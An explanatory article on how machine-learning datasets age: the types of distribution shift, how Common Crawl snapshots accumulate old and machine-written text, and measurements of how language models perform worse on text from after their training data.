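# Distribution shift over time: why datasets age and whether algorithms can be made robust to it

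## What it means for a dataset to age

Distribution shift over time, also called temporal shift, is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it later receives, caused by the passage of time. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) describe a sophisticated spam filter that took a few years to develop and ask whether it will still be usable, given that spam has changed since work on it began. The filter still runs as designed, but its dataset has aged in the sense that the old emails, though unaltered, no longer resemble the mail that arrives now.

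### One distribution, or one for each date

To build such a model, developers gather a training set, in which each example pairs an input x (an email, a photograph, a loan application) with the right answer y, called the label. They run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Then they score the model on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

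That score is a forecast of how the model will do on cases nobody has labelled yet, and it depends on an assumption about where examples come from. The distribution P(x, y) gives the probabilities with which inputs x and labels y occur together in a given source. Textbook methods treat training examples, test examples and future cases as random draws from the same P(x, y). If that holds, a model that gets 86% of a large test set right will get about 86% right in use. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) suspected that the assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

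Standard training leans on it too. The technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and the procedure looks for the model f with the smallest average error on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here the loss ℓ measures how bad the answer f(xᵢ) is when the label is yᵢ. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this average in place of the expected loss over the whole population, which developers usually cannot compute. The formula does not include dates, so an email from ten years ago counts as much as one from yesterday.

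To describe ageing, we can write P_t(x, y) for the data distribution in period t. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built from dated data, sets the problem up this way. A training set usually spans several periods, so its distribution is a weighted mixture, Σ λ_t P_t(x, y), where λ_t is the share of examples from period t. A test set from later years is a mixture with different weights. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out data from the training period, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data from outside it. The distribution need not change every period, and may well be the same in two neighbouring years.

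### Three things that can change

The dated distribution factors in two ways:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(y | x) P_t(x) = P_t(x | y) P_t(y)

P_t(x) is how common each input is, P_t(y) is how common each label is, and the vertical bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models of student learning, uses these factors to sort shifts into the usual three kinds.

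Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). A lender's customers might grow younger on average, while a customer of a given age and income remains as likely to repay as before. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the correct answer for the same input changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a change in tax law, which changes which taxpayers count as compliant even if none of them behaves differently. Many papers call this "concept drift", but some, including Webb and colleagues' paper, use that term for any change in P(x, y).

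The three kinds of shift overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose a headline about senators questioning the head of a social network is equally likely to appear among politics headlines and technology headlines. If 80% of all headlines are about politics and the rest about technology, the chance that this one belongs to politics is 80%. If the split becomes even, the chance falls to 50%. Only the label frequencies changed, but by Bayes' rule P(y | x) changed too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists label shift, under the name "prior probability shift", among the shifts that alter P(y | x). It is convenient to reserve "concept shift" for changes in the relationship between input and label that changing label frequencies do not explain. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) also note in *Drift Happens* that the three often occur together.

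### A headline classifier

Consider a model that sorts news headlines into politics and technology, a cut-down version of one of the Wild-Time tasks, with invented numbers. The model is right on 90% of politics headlines and 70% of technology headlines. During the training years 80% of headlines are about politics, so overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86.

A few years later the site publishes as much technology as politics. Headlines of each kind still read as they used to, so the model still gets 90% and 70% of them right, but overall accuracy is now

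0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80.

Label shift alone cost six points. The model became no worse at either subject; the subject it finds harder became more common.

The technology words can also change meaning. Yao and colleagues report an example from the titles of research papers, where "neural network attack" was once a popular phrase in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. If such changes lower accuracy on technology to 60%, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75, a further drop of five points due to concept shift.

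The overall score does not show which kind of shift caused the drop. Accuracy on technology headlines could also fall to 60% through covariate shift, if headlines began to cover products that did not exist in the training years but no word changed its meaning. The overall score would still be 75%.

The right repair depends on the cause of the shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a way to correct for pure label shift without labelling any new headlines. The model correctly tags 90% of politics headlines as politics, but it also gives that tag to 30% of technology headlines. If p is the new share of politics headlines, the fraction of all headlines tagged "politics" should be 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p). The developers find that 60% of the new headlines have this tag, so p = 0.5. They can then reweight the old examples to match the new mix and retrain the model.

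Once technology accuracy has dropped to 60%, though, the fraction tagged "politics" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the same equation yields p ≈ 0.58, even though the true share is still 0.5. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that each label's inputs look as they did in training, and the developers can't tell from the calculation that they no longer do.

### How fast the change comes

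Shifts also differ in their timing. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, illustrates this with a newspaper reader called Kate. Her interests change suddenly when an editor assigns her an article and overnight she wants to read about meat prices in New Zealand. They change gradually as her wish to buy a flat grows over some months and property news takes up more of her reading. Her interest in the biographies of Formula 1 drivers is a recurring change, because it comes and goes with the races. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives an example of sudden change across a population, the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour.

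Webb and colleagues turned these descriptions into definitions using a distance D(t, u) between the distributions at two dates. A change is sudden if the transition between stable periods takes no longer than a set limit. It is gradual if the distribution never moves by more than a set amount within any short part of the transition. A distribution recurs if a later stable period is at distance zero from an earlier one. The user chooses the limits to suit the application. Webb and colleagues also distinguish the distance between the start and end points from the length of the path between them, which is useful for seasonal data. A shop may find no difference between this December and last December, even if customers' purchases changed during the year and its recommendation system was still suggesting Christmas goods in February.

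The pace and pattern of change affect what a learner can do about it. Gradual change may leave a trend in the training data that a model can extrapolate, which is one reason Yao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to it. A sudden change may leave no trace in earlier data. When earlier conditions return, data that looked obsolete becomes useful again.

### Which part of the data is old

The effect on a score depends on whether the training set, the test set or both have aged.

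The most familiar case is a model trained on old data and applied to new inputs. Hand studied records of 92,258 customers who took out unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997, of whom 8.86% turned out to be bad risks. He built a classification rule on data from just before the start of a period, then tracked its error rate through the period without updating it. The rule's performance deteriorated, and since its coefficients were fixed, Hand attributed this to changes in the customers.

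A model trained on new data can lose marks on an old test set for being up to date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question set from 2023 whose answer key lists China as the most populous country, though the right answer is now India. The paper examined five popular sets of factual questions and found that, by July 2025, the key was outdated for between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers can change over time. Eight language models released in 2023 and 2024 were marked wrong for giving the current answer to roughly 8% to 24% of such questions, depending on the model and the set. These figures are approximate because an automatic search supplied the current answers, and human checkers found it accurate only about 90% of the time. A test set's age is also a poor guide to how outdated it is, since the oldest of the five, from 2017, was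 less outdated than one from 2019.

The same thing can happen where there is no answer key. Developers often score a language model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and raise e to the result. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it had guessed at random among twenty tokens. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained three models of identical design on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020, and tested them on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a set of sentences from news articles gathered in 2011. Models trained on more recent pages had higher perplexity. Anyone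 who used the benchmark to measure general language ability would have concluded that newer training data makes models worse.

When the training set and test set are both old, a good score is weak evidence of how well the model works today. The headline classifier would still score 86% on a test set from its training years, but it classified 75% of current headlines correctly. Hand quotes Hoadley's warning that the test sample is supposed to represent the future population but is "usually a random sample of the current population". Jiang and colleagues found a small version of the problem in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a supporting passage. Without the passages, one model's answers matched present-day facts slightly more often than they matched the old answer key, by 2.67 percentage points. With the passages, which supported the old answers, they matched present-day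 facts 12.22 points less often than they matched the key.

### Early history, and two responses

Schlimmer and Granger coined the term "concept drift" in 1986, in work on learning step by step from noisy data. Žliobaitė counts three later waves of interest, around 1998, around 2004 and from 2007 onwards, the last driven by growing streams of data and more computing power. This literature mostly dealt with models that receive examples one after another and can adjust as they go.

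Hand criticized the steady run of papers in which a new, elaborate classifier beats an old, simple one by a small margin. He argued that such margins often come from fine detail in the training distribution, which is the part least likely to last. In the loan data, a decision tree at first outperformed a simple linear rule, but its advantage faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank could not have a complete, unbiased set of outcomes for the first 5,000 customers until two years after the last of them had signed. By then it would be dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer, and the tree would have gone into service just as its advantage ran out. Three years later, the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gathered work on the problem under the name "dataset shift". In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues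 (2021) cite both that volume and Hand's paper as evidence that the problem is longstanding.

One of the two ways to respond to ageing is to change the data, by collecting new examples and retraining, replacing outdated test sets, or choosing material that dates slowly. Lenders were already updating their rules every few months when Hand wrote, but because of the two-year wait for outcomes, even a newly collected dataset can already be out of date.

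The other response is to change the algorithm, so that a model trained on old data holds up better on new data. Its advocates reason that no dataset stays current. Hand's preference for simple rules was an early form of this response. In his *Rejoinder* to commentators, he agreed that statisticians had powerful methods for drifting populations, but asked how often anyone built them into a classifier. No such method can work against every possible change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the pictures stay the same. An algorithm given only the new pictures cannot detect the swap. To do better than standard training, an algorithm needs some assumption about what stays the same between the old and new data, or about how the rest will change.

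## How the web changes between one scrape and the next

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied publicly accessible web pages since 2008 and publishes a new round of copies, called a crawl snapshot, about once a month. Developers of language models take much of their training text from these snapshots. Most of the text in a snapshot from July 2026 is years older than that, so using a new snapshot does not by itself make a dataset current. Snapshots a few years apart also differ in which sites they cover and in how much of their text was written by machines.

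### From a crawl to training text

A scrape starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines the 71 snapshots published from January 2019 to August 2026. A typical crawl lasted about 13 days, and the average snapshot held 2.74 billion captured pages. A snapshot's date is when the crawler visited, so it can include any page the server still delivers during the crawl, whether someone wrote it the day before or in 2009.

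Next, software extracts the text. Common Crawl supplies each page as full HTML and as a second file with only the body text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found a publication date in the HTML of only about 10% to 15% of pages, and the text-only file omits the HTML. For most documents, then, the only date a developer has is the crawl date. Visokay and colleagues also found that they could extract at least 500 characters of main text from only 58% of captures. Among those captures, the share with 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% over the period, so the same 500-character minimum yields a different mix of page lengths in different snapshots.

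Developers then filter the text and choose how much of each source to use. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, describe how this worked for three widely used collections:

- C4 comes from a single snapshot, from April 2019. Its filters discard pages with obscene words, boilerplate or computer code.
- RefinedWeb draws on snapshots from 2008 to February 2023. It leaves out wikipedia.org and some other sites, so that developers can add clean copies of those themselves.
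- The Pile combines web text from snapshots between 2013 and 2020 with other sources, including a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020 that its makers counted three times.

Choices like these set the weights λ_t in the mixture Σ λ_t P_t, usually without anyone knowing what the weights are.

The last step is to remove duplicates, since the same text turns up on many sites and in one snapshot after another. C4 was deduplicated by keeping one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, and the Pile by comparing whole documents. Such methods work well on identical copies, but if an article changed slightly between 2017 and 2022, they may keep both versions, including the outdated facts.

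### Old copies under a new label

Developers often announce a knowledge cutoff for a language model, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from the model's effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia, which is the date of the version of that source that best matches the model.

To estimate a model's effective cutoff, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results for each month, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data. The low point is sometimes broad, so the cutoff is better read as a range of dates than as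 a single month. To check their estimates, they searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for near-copies of the same pages and matched each copy to the version it most resembled.

Three models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that training data were versions from before 2023. FalconRW, a model trained only on RefinedWeb, had an effective cutoff of around January 2020, even though RefinedWeb's snapshots run to 2023. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, but it still contained Wikipedia articles that other websites had copied.

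Cheng and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. First, new snapshots contain a lot of old text. A 2023 snapshot holds versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, so a developer who adds recent snapshots to bring a model up to date also adds more old text. Second, deduplication misses some copies. In C4, the researchers found two documents that differed only in their spacing, and elsewhere they found pairs that differed only in citation numbers. RedPajama's web text still contained exact copies after its developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

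Removing duplicates can even move a collection's effective cutoff earlier. The Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on the original Pile and one on the Pile without duplicates. The second version lost the sharp low point in March 2020 and has an earlier effective cutoff, because deduplication removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia that had outweighed older versions from the web.

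These measurements probably show the problem at its worst, since Cheng and colleagues picked pages that people constantly rewrite. They also tested models on New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Models whose web data ended in 2020 began to do worse on articles from early that year, in line with their stated cutoffs. People rarely rewrite news articles years after publication, so the training data doesn't contain many older versions of them.

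### Pages that vanish

Snapshots accumulate old text even though much of the old web no longer exists. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center took about 90,000 pages from Common Crawl's archives for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter no longer existed. Most of these were missing from sites that still worked, but for 9% of the whole sample, the entire site had stopped functioning. The loss was 38% for pages collected in 2013, about 20% for 2021 and 8% for 2023.

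This understates how much the web had changed. The researchers counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine unambiguous error codes, so a page whose content had been completely replaced counted as surviving. Other samples give higher figures. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* cites a study of 27.3 million addresses first archived between 1996 and 2021, about 65% of which were dead by 2023.

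The Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of pages in its Wayback Machine, also looked up the addresses in Pew's general sample. It had copies of about half of the dead pages, but only about 38% of those from 2013. It had nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample, partly because it had taken in recent Common Crawl data, the source of Pew's sample.

Web pages disappear over time, which affects old and new datasets differently. A snapshot from 2013 contains text that a crawler can no longer find, so nobody could rebuild it by crawling the same addresses today. A snapshot from 2026 can include only the 2013 pages that stayed online for thirteen years, and these may not be typical of what people wrote in 2013.

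### Sites that close to crawlers

Other pages are still online but off limits to some crawlers. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, and they can set different rules for different crawlers. The law does not enforce these instructions, though the major search engines respect them. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced these files back to 2016 for about 14,000 sites whose text went into C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, another large web collection. They called a token restricted if its site completely barred at least one of seven organizations, among them OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

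The restricted share of tokens in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. It rose far more on the sites that supplied the most text, from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and on news sites within that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced named crawlers for AI training, which gave site owners something specific to block.

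The headline figures overstate what Common Crawl lost, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only OpenAI. C4's largest sites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their tokens and Common Crawl's from 13.3%. The figures also don't show what developers left out of their training data, since some have reportedly ignored robots.txt.

Later counts vary mainly with the choice of sites. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 9.5% of the million most popular websites barred Common Crawl's crawler in August and September 2025. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports 41.3% for the sites it tracks. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites block AI crawlers, compared with under 10% of the top retailers.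 Some blocking no longer relies on crawlers' cooperation. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025.

Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions of this kind push training data towards older content. If a news site closed to crawlers in 2023, a collection built from many snapshots still includes its articles from the snapshots up to 2022 but gets no new ones. The New York Times is an extreme case because Common Crawl stopped collecting its articles and also removed them from recent snapshots, which is why Cheng and colleagues' news test ends in July 2020.

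### Pages written by machines

The pages that do enter a new snapshot increasingly contain text from language models. Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It used Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-generated, and flagged pages that scored 0.2 or higher. That threshold brought the results close to those of Pangram 3.3, the same company's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that both scored. Because most pages are human-written, two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement.

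In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of pages. It flagged 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. It also flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from 2021 and 2022, when there was very little AI text. Pangram 3.3 flagged far fewer of those early pages, so most of that 1% were probably false positives.

These three numbers give a rough idea of how old the July 2026 snapshot is. Let s be the share of its pages published after ChatGPT's release. If the detector flags 35% of those and 1% of the older ones, then

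0.35s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.10,

so s = 0.09 / 0.34, or about 26%. On this estimate, nearly three-quarters of the English pages in the snapshot were more than three and a half years old.

The 35% figure is the weak point because it comes from the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a date, which are not a random sample. Sites that date their pages may well be news sites or blogs, and may use AI more or less than other sites. The same equation would give s ≈ 47% if the true rate for all new pages were 20%, and about 18% if it were 50%.

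AI text is also spread unevenly. In the first half of 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com sites, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov. False positives could account for much of the last two figures, and the .gov figure is about five pages out of 669. A collection that favours university and government sites would have changed much less than one that covers all sites.

The wording of pages has also changed. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common, though it is still rare. This is a change in P(x), the frequency of different inputs.

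### Why the counts differ

Visokay and colleagues get a much higher figure from the same archive. They estimate that 24% of all pages in the August 2026 snapshot, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited. They too relied mainly on Open Pangram, but added a second detector for English pages and corrected for both false positives and missed AI text. They measured false positives by running the detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, and misses by using collections of text known to come from AI. Open Pangram caught only about 72% of fully AI-written English text that was not part of its training data.

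Misses at that rate cannot explain the whole gap. If Pew's detector caught 72% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of about 13%, still far below 33%. The teams also prepared their samples differently. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, and they found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. Their detector setting flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages they sampled from before 2022, against about 1% in Pew's study, which suggests that Pew used a stricter threshold and missed more AI pages. Nobody has run both procedures on the same pages, so the size of each effect is unknown.

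The higher estimate also makes the snapshot look newer. If a third of the English pages contain AI text, and almost none of that text predates ChatGPT, then at least a third of the English pages must have been created or edited since its release. That is more than the 26% from Pew's numbers, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of pages.

Two other counts cover only new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for each of 33 months, August 2022 to May 2025, using the earliest saved copy of each page. By the end of that period, the commercial detector Pangram v3 classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's researchers say their own 35% is in line with this, but their figure covers everything dated since late 2022, while the other covers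 only what was new in mid-2025. Because AI text is increasing, the share among the newest pages should be higher than the average over several years, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to.

Graphite, a search marketing firm, found even more AI-generated text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the firm examined 65,000 Common Crawl URLs with publication dates from January 2020 to May 2025, and counted an article as AI-generated if its detector classified half or less of the text as human-written. AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two were roughly equal after that. The sample contains only articles and list-style pieces, which are cheap to produce in bulk, and leaves out paywalled sites that block Common Crawl, where people presumably still write most of the text.

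### Training on machine-written text

None of these studies trained a model on the pages it counted, so they do not show whether the spread of AI text makes models more or less accurate. The usual fear is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones. Dolezal and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues for this effect. *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet* (Martínez and Hernández, 2023) reports an early experiment with image generators in which picture quality also fell as the share of AI-generated training images grew, though it describes the result as preliminary.

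Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to the web. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether models collapse only when they learn from their own line of predecessors, or also when they learn from text by many different models, as is found online. They expect any damage to be confined to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because later stages mostly use data made specifically for them.

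Their own measurements suggest that AI text makes a corpus more uniform without making it noticeably less accurate. Pages that the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages. Human fact-checkers, however, found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and the share of false claims. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a modest link.

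## Why language models do worse on text written after their training data

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Events change what people write, so a model trained before an event is worse at predicting text written after it. The best-known measurements of this decline date from 2021 and used models far smaller than today's. Tests from 2026 show that current models still lack facts from after their training, but the evidence that they also lose skill is much weaker.

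### What events change in a text

For a language model, the input x is the text so far and the label y is the next word. When a fact changes, the same input can have a different correct next word, which is concept shift. For example, the name that should follow "the prime minister of New Zealand is" changed when Jacinda Ardern took office in late 2017, and a model trained on earlier text was unlikely to predict hers.

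New names cause two kinds of shift for a language model. An example is "Novichok", the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018. If the name appears in the text so far, it causes covariate shift because it is an unfamiliar input. If it is the next word, it causes concept shift, because a model trained before 2018 gives it almost no probability in sentences where it has since become common. A headline classifier doesn't predict words, so new names cause only covariate shift for it.

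An election year brings more political news. This is covariate shift for a language model, because more of its input is a kind of text that was already in its training data. For a classifier that labels text by topic, it is label shift. Word use also drifts without any single event causing it. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) imagine a phone's autocomplete trained on hundred-year-old letters, which would suggest phrases that people no longer use. This is concept shift, because people now follow the same opening words with different ones.

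### Predicting the next two years of news

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues tested how fast these changes add up. They used three dated collections: news from 2007 to 2019, a much larger set of news reaching back to 1969, and abstracts of scientific papers. On each collection, they trained two models of the same design, each with 287 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on equal amounts of text. They trained one only on documents from before October 2017, and for the other, the control, they replaced some of the oldest documents with ones from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. Because some months have longer articles, which raise any model's perplexity, the researchers compared the two models' scores instead of looking only at the first model's.

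The model without recent text had higher perplexity than the control, by 6.3% on the smaller news collection, 7.9% on the abstracts and 16% on the larger news collection. On the smaller news collection, its perplexity was 22.5 compared with 21.1 for the control, so the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the correct next word was about 4.5% instead of 4.7%. The gap widened over the two years in all three collections. Its size depends partly on how much of the control's training text came from the test years, which was 35% in the larger news collection and only 6% in the smaller one.

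The model's predictions got worse fastest for proper nouns and numbers. It predicted poorly the names of politicians and others who had become prominent, such as Bolsonaro and Khashoggi, and terms such as "MeToo". Predictions of common nouns worsened less per word, but common nouns are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Performance fell faster on text about politics and sport than on text about lifestyle.

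Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 "emerging new words", which occurred at least 50 times in the test documents and were either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The model's perplexity was about 110 on these words and 22 on all words. They made up only about 0.7% of the text, so they had a limited effect on the average. The model predicted a new word much better the second time it appeared in an article, provided the first occurrence was still within the stretch of text the model could use. In that case, perplexity fell from 695 at the first occurrence to 76 at the second. Otherwise, perplexity at the second occurrence was 2,719.

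A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had 5.5% lower perplexity overall, but its perplexity rose over time at about the same rate as the smaller model's. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text outperformed the larger one trained without it. The larger model was only 60% bigger, a small difference compared with how much models have grown since.

Perplexity counts every word equally, including many that no user cares about. To see the effect on a task, the researchers asked models 438 questions about who held various government posts in 11 countries in 2019. The models had to answer from what they had learned in training, and their accuracy fell substantially as the end of the training data moved back from 2019 towards 2012. In a reading test, where each question came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly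 as well on questions from 2009 as one whose training data ran a year later. The two results are not directly comparable, because the reading test involved a gap of only one year, but copying an answer from a supplied article does require little knowledge of the news.

### Why some tasks age faster

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues collected eight tasks with dated examples. For each task and period, they fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-2, a language model already trained on general text, on labelled examples from that period. They used roughly equal numbers of examples for each period and tested the resulting models on earlier and later periods. Over five years, scores fell by as much as 40 F1 points for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, and by as little as 1 point for predicting a Yelp review's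 rating.

F1 combines two measures of how well a classifier handles one label, such as "Republican". Precision, P, is the share of tweets tagged Republican that really are. Recall, R, is the share of Republican tweets that get the tag. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

usually multiplied by 100, so the score is low if either part is low. Luu and colleagues calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results.

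The party classifier fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 on that year's tweets and 48.4 on those from 2020, which is no better than random guessing. By 2020, Democratic tweets outnumbered Republican ones by about two to one. At that ratio, tossing a coin for each tweet gives an F1 of 57 for Democrats and 40 for Republicans, or about 49 on average.

About 30 points of the 43-point fall came from fine-tuning on old examples. That is the gap between the old classifier and one fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 when both were tested on the same 2020 tweets. The rest of the fall came from the 2020 tweets being harder to classify, since even the newer classifier scored only 78.0 on them.

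Label shift explains little of the loss. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio later reversed. But if a classifier recognized 96% of Republican tweets and 86% of Democratic ones in both years, reversing the ratio would lower its average F1 only from about 92 to 89. Most of the loss must come from changes in what each party's politicians wrote. Luu and colleagues did not separate the causes, but an obvious candidate is the change of president in January 2017, after which criticism of the president would have come mainly from the other party. That would be concept shift, because the correct label for the same kind of tweet would have switched.

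To compare tasks, the researchers fitted a line to each task's scores and calculated the average loss for each year between training and test data:

| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summarizing news | 1.38 |
| Person, organization or place in a tweet | 0.96 |
| Rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The summarizing task uses a different score, based on overlap with a reference summary. The vocabulary of Yelp reviews changed little over the period, which helps explain why that task aged so slowly. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two tasks that use tweets aged eight times as fast as the other. The two fastest-ageing tasks both involve identifying who produced a text, and the clues are often people and disputes that were current at the time. By contrast, a model can identify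 "Finola" as a person in "my twin sister, Finola, and I" from the rest of the sentence alone.

### Old pretraining data and old task data

A classifier like these learns from two datasets, the general text used for pretraining and the labelled examples used for fine-tuning, and either can be out of date. Luu and colleagues tested whether updating only the general text would help. They trained GPT-2 further on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning it on labelled tweets from 2015, and its score on 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8. Fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 raised the score to 78.0. In a task that sorts terms from computer science abstracts, extra training on scientific text raised the score by more than nine points, but text from before 2000 helped almost as much as text from 2010 to 2016, so the gain came mostly from the subject matter.

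Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, varied the age of the entire pretraining set. This mattered because developers kept building on old models. They estimated that a few model families pretrained before 2020 still made up about 58% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in April 2023. They pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on a version of C4 that stopped at a different year (2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022). For five of Luu and colleagues' tasks, they then fine-tuned each model on each available year and tested it on every year.

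Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data, and by 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data. If both declines are roughly linear, pretraining data nine years out of date lowers scores about as much as fine-tuning data a little over one year out of date.

Models did worse when their pretraining data came from a different time than the test, even after fine-tuning on the full set of labelled examples from the test year. The loss was larger when the test was newer than the pretraining data, but it also occurred when the test was older. For example, models pretrained on data up to 2022 did worse on tests from the Obama years than models with older pretraining data. In a much smaller model of 20 million parameters, the age of the pretraining data made almost no difference. Longpre and colleagues suggest that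 such models may be too small to use subtle signs of date. Together with the result from *Mind the Gap*, this gives no reason to expect that increasing a model's size alone slows its ageing.

The 0.4 figure may be too low for text that is truly old or new. As the earlier work on effective cutoffs found, a web collection that stops at 2022 includes many pages written long before then. The four pretraining sets therefore differed less than their dates suggest.

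### How much current text an old collection is worth

Differences in F1 or perplexity are hard to translate into a decision about data. Valavi and colleagues instead measured the value of old text by how much current text would train a model to predict current text equally well. They estimated that 100 MB of text loses half its value in about seven years, meaning it is then as useful for training as 50 MB of current text.

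The researchers used Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018, divided into periods that were each one month long from 2012 onwards. For each period, they trained small versions of GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters, on amounts of text that doubled from 1.25 million to 40 million words. They then fitted a power law to each period's learning curve, which plots prediction error against the amount of training text. They also tested the models on text from other periods. To value a collection from 2012 in 2018, they took the 2012 model's error on 2018 text and used the 2018 learning curve to find how much 2018 text would give the same error. For example, if a model trained on 50 million old words does as well as one trained on 40 million current words, the old text has kept 80% of its value.

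The curves for different starting years lined up closely, falling to half after roughly seven to eight years. Small errors in the fit change the estimates a lot while a collection is still fairly new. In the researchers' example, an error of 0.1 in the measured loss moves the estimate by about 5 MB where the loss is near 5, but by about 50 MB where it is near 4. A few estimates came out above 100% of the original value.

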